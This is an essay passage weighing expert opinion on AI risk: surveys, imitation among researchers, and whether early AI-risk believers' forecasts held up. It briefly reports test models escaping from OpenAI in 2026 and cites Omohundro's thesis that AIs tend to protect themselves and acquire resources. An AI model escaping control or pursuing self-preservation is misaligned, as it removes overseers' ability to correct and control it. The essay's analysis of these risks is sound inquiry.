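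Yann LeCun saw the same models and drew the opposite conclusion, so the models did not settle the matter even among the people who understood them best. They were also much better evidence about how capable AI would become than about whether a superhuman system would keep the goals its makers gave it. Faster progress raises the risk by leaving less time to solve alignment, but someone who thought in 2022 that alignment was easy had little reason to change their mind after talking to a chatbot.

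### An end to embarrassment

Some researchers may have held the same opinion all along and only later said so publicly. The steady median fits this explanation well. Anonymous survey answers carry no risk of ridicule, so if embarrassment had kept researchers quiet in public, their answers would have been much the same before and after they began to speak. Karnofsky had also met researchers who were reluctant to discuss the subject for fear of seeming unserious.

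If Jacob Coxon is right, senior people at AI companies still choose milder words in public, and embarrassment has not disappeared. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed *Pacing the Frontier* because it would help establish "common knowledge" that the world might need ways to coordinate. His reason suggests that not everyone already knew what others thought.

How much a modest person should learn from newly candid experts depends on what they already knew. Someone who had read the 2016 survey learned the names of some worried researchers, but very little about how common worry was. Anyone who had taken public silence as a sign of safety had more to correct, and should return to the credence they would have had if they had ignored the silence. Public statements may now be biased in the other direction, because doubters may keep quiet in a company where colleagues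 speak openly of catastrophe.

### Imitation

Researchers may also have followed their most famous colleagues. Bengio was not following Hinton's public warning, since he signed the letter calling for a pause more than a month before Hinton left Google. But the two had known each other for decades, and many later signatories knew that both were worried. A younger researcher could reasonably have taken their alarm as evidence that the concern had some basis.

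The October 2023 survey is evidence against the idea that researchers copied Hinton's views on a large scale. If thousands of them had adopted his alarm in May, their risk estimates five months later should have been higher than in 2022. Warnings from eminent researchers may have changed what people were willing to sign more than what they believed. Some researchers may also have moved towards Hinton's view while others, annoyed by the headlines, moved away from it.

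When experts speak out together, it can be hard to tell from outside whether they are imitating each other or disclosing views they already held. Several well-known researchers spoke out within two days of Coxon's resignation, and Zeteo collected nine such warnings under a single headline. Coxon clearly affected when they spoke, but had much less effect on what some of them thought. Paul Christiano, whose warning Chivers reported that week, had been estimating the risk for years. Repeating his opinion that week did not make it a second opinion, so it deserves the weight it had before Coxon resigned, plus any added by new evidence Christiano cited.

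### What a copied opinion is worth

An invented example shows how much depends on who copied whom. A modest person starts with a 10 per cent credence that the worry about AI is well founded. An eminent researcher who thinks the matter through would issue a warning 60 per cent of the time if the worry is well founded and 20 per cent of the time if it is not. One such warning triples the odds and raises the person's credence to 25 per cent. Then two more eminent researchers issue warnings.

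| How the other two researchers decided | Credence after all three warnings |
|---|---|
| Each thought it through alone | 75% |
| Each had an even chance of simply copying the first | 37% |
| Each was certain to copy the first | 25% |

In the last case, the second and third warnings would have followed the first whether or not it was right, so they add no evidence. In the middle case they add a little. The letter carries the same three names in every case, so an outsider can't tell from it which case is true.

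The same problem limits the gain from averaging many opinions. A bigger group is always better if people's errors are independent, but if their errors are correlated, because they read the same book or were impressed by the same chatbot, the average of *n* opinions is only as accurate as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones, where *r* is the correlation between any two people's errors. With a correlation of 0.2, averaging the opinions of the 350 or so people who signed the 2023 statement is about as accurate as averaging those of five independent judges. The same is true for the 2,778 respondents to that year's survey, and would be true for a million people. With a correlation of 0.05, the limit is twenty independent judges.

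Nobody knows the real correlation, but the formula suggests that a modest person should consult experts with different training and social circles before consulting more experts of the same kind.

Someone who agrees with another person still adds evidence, though, if they would have objected to a bad argument. In his work on choosing between experts, Alvin Goldman points out that a follower's agreement adds no evidence if the follower would have agreed with the leader whatever the leader said. If Hinton had based his warning on a mistake about neural networks, Bengio could have spotted it, but Prince Harry, who signed the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence, could not have. Shared evidence is a separate problem. Hinton and Bengio may each have thought carefully about the same few language models, and both could still be wrong if those models were misleading.

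This reasoning also applies to doubters. Many people who said before 2023 that AI experts were unworried got the claim from the same few quotations. Researchers who had barely thought about the subject may have been calm because their colleagues seemed calm, much like the students in the smoky room.

### What researchers have said since 2023

In the 2024 AI Impacts survey that Scott Alexander cites, more than half of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. This may not be a rise from the 5 per cent median, because the share who gave at least 10 per cent in 2023 was already between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. The highest share must have come from the question about people losing control of AI, the only version with a median of 10 per cent. If Alexander's figure comes from the same version, hardly anything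 changed in a year, but if it comes from the broader question about future AI advances, worry rose substantially.

Opinions about how fast AI should advance may have moved further, but the available surveys asked different questions and don't clearly show a shift. In 2023 AI Impacts asked researchers what speed of worldwide progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 per cent preferred slower progress, 38 per cent preferred faster, and the rest chose the current speed. In the summer of 2024, the team at University College London asked whether companies and researchers should develop AI as quickly as possible. About four in ten were against and 29 per cent in favour, according to Tech Brew (2025). Someone can want faster progress and still think "as quickly as possible" reckless.

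*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that, by November 2026, more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. If the respondents were comparable to those surveyed in 2023, support for going slower had grown by more than fifteen percentage points in three years. Some of that increase could instead reflect differences in who replied. Most of the authors AI Impacts surveyed do not build frontier systems. A 2023 survey of people closer to those systems, or of people already interested in self-improving AI, might also have found a majority for slowing down.

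The wording also differs. The 2023 question covered all AI progress, while the 2026 result is about the frontier. A researcher who wants companies to slow down their most powerful models but wants medical AI to advance faster might have answered "faster" in 2023 and "slow down" in 2026 without changing their mind. The 2026 figure also combines people who want a somewhat slower pace with people who want a halt, and these two groups would disagree about almost any actual policy.

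The events of 2026 could support all three explanations. AI had become far more capable, more than a thousand employees of AI companies had publicly asked for ways to control the pace, and Coxon's resignation had made the subject hard to avoid. But some researchers may have changed their answers without changing their minds about either the danger or the ideal speed. "Slower" means slower than the current pace, and AI was advancing much faster in 2026 than in 2023, so someone who wanted slightly faster progress in 2023 could want slower progress in 2026.

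## Whether the early believers were proved right

The early believers in AI risk made several claims, and events have properly tested only one of them. Even so, by late 2026 many people who had once ignored the early believers thought events had proved them right.

The progress claim, that AI would become extremely capable within decades, has come true. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and in 2026 they produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. As late as December 2025, *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* said that AI could do little of practical value and that artificial general intelligence was not close. It cited a survey in which 76 per cent of AI experts thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. Those experts may be right that new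 methods are needed, but the 2026 results refuted the idea that AI could do little.

The claim that AI poses a serious risk has won wide support among experts, but that support does not confirm it. A good outcome would also be little evidence against it. If people built superintelligence and survived, someone who had put the risk at 5 per cent would have given that result a 95 per cent chance, and a sceptic who had put it at 0.1 per cent would have given it 99.9 per cent, so an outsider could not tell from the result which of them had judged better. Smaller accidents are more informative. The test models that escaped from OpenAI in July 2026 did something that early believers had warned about, though according to Yann LeCun the escape is mainly evidence of bad security.

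The claim that doom is likely is untested, because it concerns superintelligence, which nobody has built. Survival after it is built would be strong evidence against the claim, though nobody would be left to record the opposite result. Someone who gave catastrophe a 95 per cent chance would have expected people to survive only one time in 20, while someone who gave it 5 per cent would have expected survival 19 times in 20.

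### What Matthews took back

Matthews regrets dismissing the possibility that AI would improve quickly and transform society. He does not regret failing to share the believers' exact estimates, since they disagreed with one another in 2015 and still do. He had thought that devoting a career to AI was a bad bet. At the 2015 conference, he met Chris Olah, Amanda Askell and Buck Shlegeris. Olah, who worked on AI at Google, went on to co-found Anthropic and largely created the field that studies the inner workings of AI models. Askell, then a philosophy student, later shaped the personality of Anthropic's model, Claude. Shlegeris, then a software engineer, founded the AI safety group Redwood Research.

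He has dropped two rules of thumb, one of which was that mainstream institutions would respond to anything really important. He now thinks they are worse at prediction than he had assumed, or have less reason to attempt it. Most computer scientists did not foresee how far deep learning would go, and he saw during the COVID-19 pandemic how unprepared businesses were for sudden change. This lesson is well supported, because Holden Karnofsky had also found that the silent experts did not have a good counterargument.

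The other rule was to distrust anything that sounded like futurism. Matthews, who saw himself as a "grumpy empiricist", could take self-driving cars seriously because companies were already testing them, but an AI that could outsmart people required too much imagination. In the summer of 2015 OpenAI did not exist, and nobody had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, so the case for powerful AI rested on abstract reasoning and extrapolation. He still thinks such reasoning is unreliable, but says it worked "shockingly well in this case". The evidence for this second lesson is weaker, because it is a single success and an unreliable method is sometimes right.

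The biggest change in Matthews's views is that he now trusts the people who predicted powerful AI early, partly because members of the same community have forecast recent events well. At the end of 2024, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford made predictions about AI in 2025 that Matthews calls very accurate. Their main mistake was to expect AI companies to earn much less than they did. Also in 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner projected that investment in AI infrastructure would reach $520 billion in 2026, and Matthews says it is on track for $650 billion to $700 billion. Matthews is still extremely sceptical of forecasts of 30 per cent annual economic growth, but in 2015 he would have dismissed them outright.

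Dated forecasts with numbers are better evidence of skill than one success over a long period, but these were forecasts of progress and money. The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between beliefs about long-term risk and accuracy on questions that now have answers. Matthews may also be remembering mostly the believers who succeeded. He says he has forgotten some of the people he met in 2015, and the three he names all became influential. Someone who gave up a career for AI safety and achieved nothing would be easier to forget. He now works for the organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI risk, so he hears from believers more often than most people do.

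People who replied to Matthews raised the more basic objection that being right about AI progress does not show that someone is right about AI risk. The commenter who called the safety community's effect on the risk "a different debate" also doubted that the community deserved much credit for the idea of dangerous AI, which films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator* had made familiar decades earlier.

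The commenter was mostly asking what the community had achieved, but the objection also applies to its forecasts. Someone whose views about computers and research led them to predict progress correctly could easily be wrong about danger, because predicting danger required a view about the goals of machines that nobody had built. Another reader suggested that Matthews should extend his new trust to people who think AI systems may be conscious. That would be an even larger step, since a good forecast of what AI can do is hardly evidence about whether it feels anything.

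### Muehlhauser's grading exercise

Luke Muehlhauser, who used to run MIRI, looked at the early believers' record more directly in 2026. The escape of OpenAI's models had made him wonder how prescient those believers had been. He gave versions of Claude four documents from before 2015 and asked how accurate each seemed and which of its claims were most clearly false. He then told the Claude models to look for problems in their own findings.

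| Document | Verdict, as Muehlhauser summarises it |
|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's paper on AI and global risk, drafted in 2006 | Mostly right about the problem, mostly wrong about the technology |
| Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives*, 2008 | Some of the drives have appeared, in AIs unlike the ones he expected |
| Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, drafted in 2013 | Mostly right about the problem, mostly wrong about the technology |
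| A 2013 conversation between Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky, Karnofsky, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei | Yudkowsky was both the most wrong and the most prescient person there |

Omohundro argued that AIs with very different goals would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. His argument depends on what a system is trying to achieve, not on how engineers build it, so he could be right about this even if he was wrong about the technology. Yudkowsky's worry about unintended goals likewise still applies, despite the forecasting errors that Ben Garfinkel listed. An argument that assumes so little about the technology can still hold if the technology develops unexpectedly, but it also gives little idea of how often a particular kind of AI will misbehave, or how badly.

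Richard Ngo reaches a similar view of the early ideas in *What just happened?* (2026), a history of the alignment field. He thinks they proved far more predictive than the standard ideas in machine learning, and gives the example that a trained model might have goals separate from its training objective. Later in the work, however, he says that events have vindicated Paul Christiano's expectation of a much slower takeoff than Yudkowsky originally predicted.

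Muehlhauser's exercise is weak evidence by itself. The grader was Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, and Muehlhauser did not check its assessments. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, took part in one of the conversations Claude graded. Claude also learned from text by people who knew how things had turned out, many of whom had read these documents. Muehlhauser chose significant documents, and people may consider a document significant partly because it has aged well. A fairer test would include documents by sceptics from the same years. Human graders could list every checkable claim before looking up what happened, without knowing which side had made it.

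Some critics also doubt that the early believers understood the problem. They say that Yudkowsky greatly exaggerated how hard it would be to specify human values, since language models now handle them fairly well. His defenders reply that a model's values might change as it reflects on them, and that nobody will know who was right about alignment until AI is more powerful. One critic adds that many of the believers' opponents denied that an AI could be misaligned at all. The believers could easily have had better arguments than those opponents and still overestimated the danger.

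### The record of other futurists

Matthews cites the Extropians as an example of speculation going badly wrong. Maxwell Tabarrok's *A Double Feature on The Extropians* (2023) describes them as techno-optimists and libertarians who discussed the future online in the 1990s. They included Yudkowsky, Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler. Hal Finney was also a member, even though he usually deferred to average opinion. Tabarrok was surprised that they had already covered so much of today's argument about AI and existential risk in 1996. But they were just as willing to estimate when people would live indefinitely and when self-reproducing machines would consume asteroids.

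In 1993, according to Elon University's record of old predictions, Drexler expected computer components to shrink to the size of molecules around 2015, so that a million supercomputers of the early 1990s would fit in a pocket. Nobody had anything close to that in 2015. A founder of the Extropy Institute defends the group's record in Roots of Progress, saying that its members discussed many ideas that people now call prophetic and that several of them created Bitcoin. This defence is compatible with Matthews's criticism, because a group that makes many bold predictions can have both impressive successes and embarrassing failures.

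Futurists in general may have a poor record. In *Futurist predictions*, Luu graded people from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, which kept him from choosing only those who had done badly. He rated 7 per cent of Ray Kurzweil's predictions as accurate. On his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky asked whether futurists' failures were a good reason to ignore arguments about the distant future. He thought better of their record than Luu does.

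A forecast that comes true after its date can be graded as wrong or as merely premature, depending on how strict the grader is. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil*, a review of Ray Kurzweil's 1999 forecasts, noted that two technologies he had predicted, live captions on glasses and translation apps for ordinary conversation, had arrived only a few years before the comment. An essayist writing about the AI bubble complains that Kurzweil often counts his own failed predictions as "essentially correct". Believers in AI risk could make the same mistake by counting any misbehaving model as proof that they were right.

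*Futurism's Track Record* assesses different kinds of prediction separately, based on impressions from a large number of old ones. Respectable opinion almost always greatly underestimated what would become technically possible. Futurists did far better, though they often expected it too soon. Neither group showed much ability to predict the long-term effects of technology on society. If that pattern holds for AI, it is not surprising that the early believers were right about progress, but their success is a poor reason to trust them about its consequences. The same pattern is a reason to distrust confident predictions that AI will be safe.

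Yudkowsky may not have the best record of predicting AI progress. Hans Moravec and Shane Legg both gave fairly precise dates decades ahead, and some people credit them with better forecasts than his. Moravec correctly predicted very early that computing power would matter most. In 2008 Legg thought there was an even chance of human-level AI by 2028, and he has barely changed his estimate since. Yudkowsky doubted that deep learning would lead all the way from Go-playing programs to artificial general intelligence. He has credited Demis Hassabis with predicting that deep learning would work, and Amodei with predicting that much larger language models would keep improving.

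Moravec welcomed the prospect of machines replacing humanity, while Legg worried about the risks of powerful AI. Because they disagreed, their success gives an outsider no reason to prefer the believers' view of the danger to a more welcoming one.

The early believers would also have been hard to pick out in advance. One admirer of their forecasts thinks they deserved only a little credence at the time, because dozens of other forecasters were wrong. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and found that the experts contradicted one another. MIRI published that paper, so MIRI's supporters had good reason to be cautious about anyone's predicted dates.

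### How much one success should count

A person can be right without having reasoned well. Someone who believed in 2005, because of a dream, that AI would be powerful by 2026 would have been right. Being right is still evidence of good reasoning, but the evidence is weaker the more often people who reason badly would have been right too.

An example with invented numbers shows how much a successful forecast should raise trust in the group that made it. In 2015 an outsider gives a 20 per cent chance that a group's judgement about technology is reliable, which is odds of 1 to 4. A reliable group has an 80 per cent chance of getting a bold forecast right and an unreliable group has a 20 per cent chance, so the reliable group is four times as likely to succeed. When the forecast comes true, the outsider multiplies the odds by four, which raises the chance that the group is reliable to 50 per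 cent. Matthews was right to trust the community much more than before, but on these figures its success is as likely to be luck as good judgement.

Suppose the group made three forecasts instead of one, and that each had the same chances of success.

| What the outsider learns | Chance that the group is reliable |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% |
| The group made one forecast, and it came true | 50% |
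| The group made three, and at least one came true | 34% |
| The group made three, and only one came true | 6% |

Even an unreliable group will probably get something right if it makes many predictions, so an outsider who hears only about its successes should be less impressed by them. The last row would be too harsh on Yudkowsky, because he made his failed forecast about nanotechnology when he was about twenty and has spent most of his career since then on AI. But the row shows why the Extropians' failures matter to anyone who credits their way of reasoning for their success with AI.

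A group's reliability on one subject is also only partial evidence of its reliability on another. If a group that is reliable about AI progress has a 40 per cent chance of being reliable about alignment, and an unreliable one has a 10 per cent chance, the outsider starts with a 16 per cent chance that the group is reliable about alignment. The group's successful forecast of progress raises that to 25 per cent. The outsider should take the group's warnings more seriously, but still has little reason to adopt its estimate of doom.

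### Whether the early believers made matters worse

Some people who accept that the early believers were right think those believers increased the danger. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, the blogger henryaj points out that Christiano and Amodei helped invent training from human feedback as an alignment technique, and that it turned language models into useful assistants. People from the same movement also worked out that language models improve predictably with scale, so companies could spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a model with much less fear of wasting the money.

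Early believers also helped start the laboratories. Ngo recounts that Yudkowsky introduced the investor Peter Thiel to Hassabis and Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, at an event that Thiel and MIRI hosted together. Thiel's colleague Luke Nosek was mainly responsible for their firm's first investment in DeepMind, so the introduction may not have been decisive. Elon Musk and Sam Altman then launched OpenAI in response to concern about AI risk. ChatGPT grew out of the WebGPT project, which several alignment researchers had joined partly because they thought a model that could look things up might be more honest.

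Nobody knows how AI would have developed without the early believers. Christiano thinks that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect without human feedback. Ngo doubts this, because OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a small model trained with human feedback to those of a model more than a hundred times larger that had learned only from examples. One reader of Ngo's history replied that AI's abilities were much easier to improve than its alignment, and that drawing attention to powerful AI would always have led some people to race towards it. Another argued that Anthropic has done more alignment work than whichever company would have taken its place.

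Even if the critics are right that the early believers had a bad effect, those beliefs could still be true. Virologists who let a dangerous virus escape from a laboratory would have made the world less safe, but they could still have been right about how dangerous it was. henryaj makes a similar comparison, and also mentions the physicist Leo Szilard, who at first kept quiet about the possibility of an atomic bomb. His decision about whether to publish the idea had no effect on whether a bomb would work.

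The believers' part in building AI makes their success weaker evidence of foresight, because people who help bring about what they predict need less skill to be right. In the example above, if an unreliable group could speed up progress itself and so had a 40 per cent chance of success, a reliable group would be only twice as likely to succeed. The outsider's confidence in the group would then rise from 20 to 33 per cent, not 50.

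### What a modest person could have known in 2015

Matthews judges his younger self partly by what happened later, but whether a modest person erred in 2015 depends on what the evidence supported then. AI Impacts did not survey researchers until 2016. Language models had not yet surprised anyone, experts disagreed about when AI would arrive, and futurists had often predicted things too early. These were good reasons to doubt that AI would transform the world by the 2020s.

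But some evidence pointed the other way. Respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey had already given even odds of human-level AI by 2040, and many of the leading researchers among them saw a real chance that it would turn out badly. Russell and Legg were publicly worried. The arguments had also received some academic scrutiny. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) analysed Omohundro's paper alongside older predictions, including Kurzweil's.

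A modest person who dismissed the risk as negligible in 2015 therefore made an avoidable mistake by inferring experts' opinions from their public silence and a few quotations when better evidence was available. Someone who put the chance of powerful AI by 2040 at roughly even, and the chance of catastrophe at a few per cent, was reasoning well, and would have been even if AI had then stalled. That person might still have donated to malaria charities if they thought nobody yet knew how to do useful research on AI risk.

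The evidence in 2015 did not require anyone to accept the likely-doom claim, nor did it justify certainty that AI would be powerful within ten years. Believers who were certain of that timeline were overconfident, although it turned out to be close to the truth. Matthews could have avoided his mistake without joining the believers. If he had followed the researchers in the survey, he would have expected human-level AI around 2040, which was much closer to the course of events than Andrew Ng's hundreds of years.
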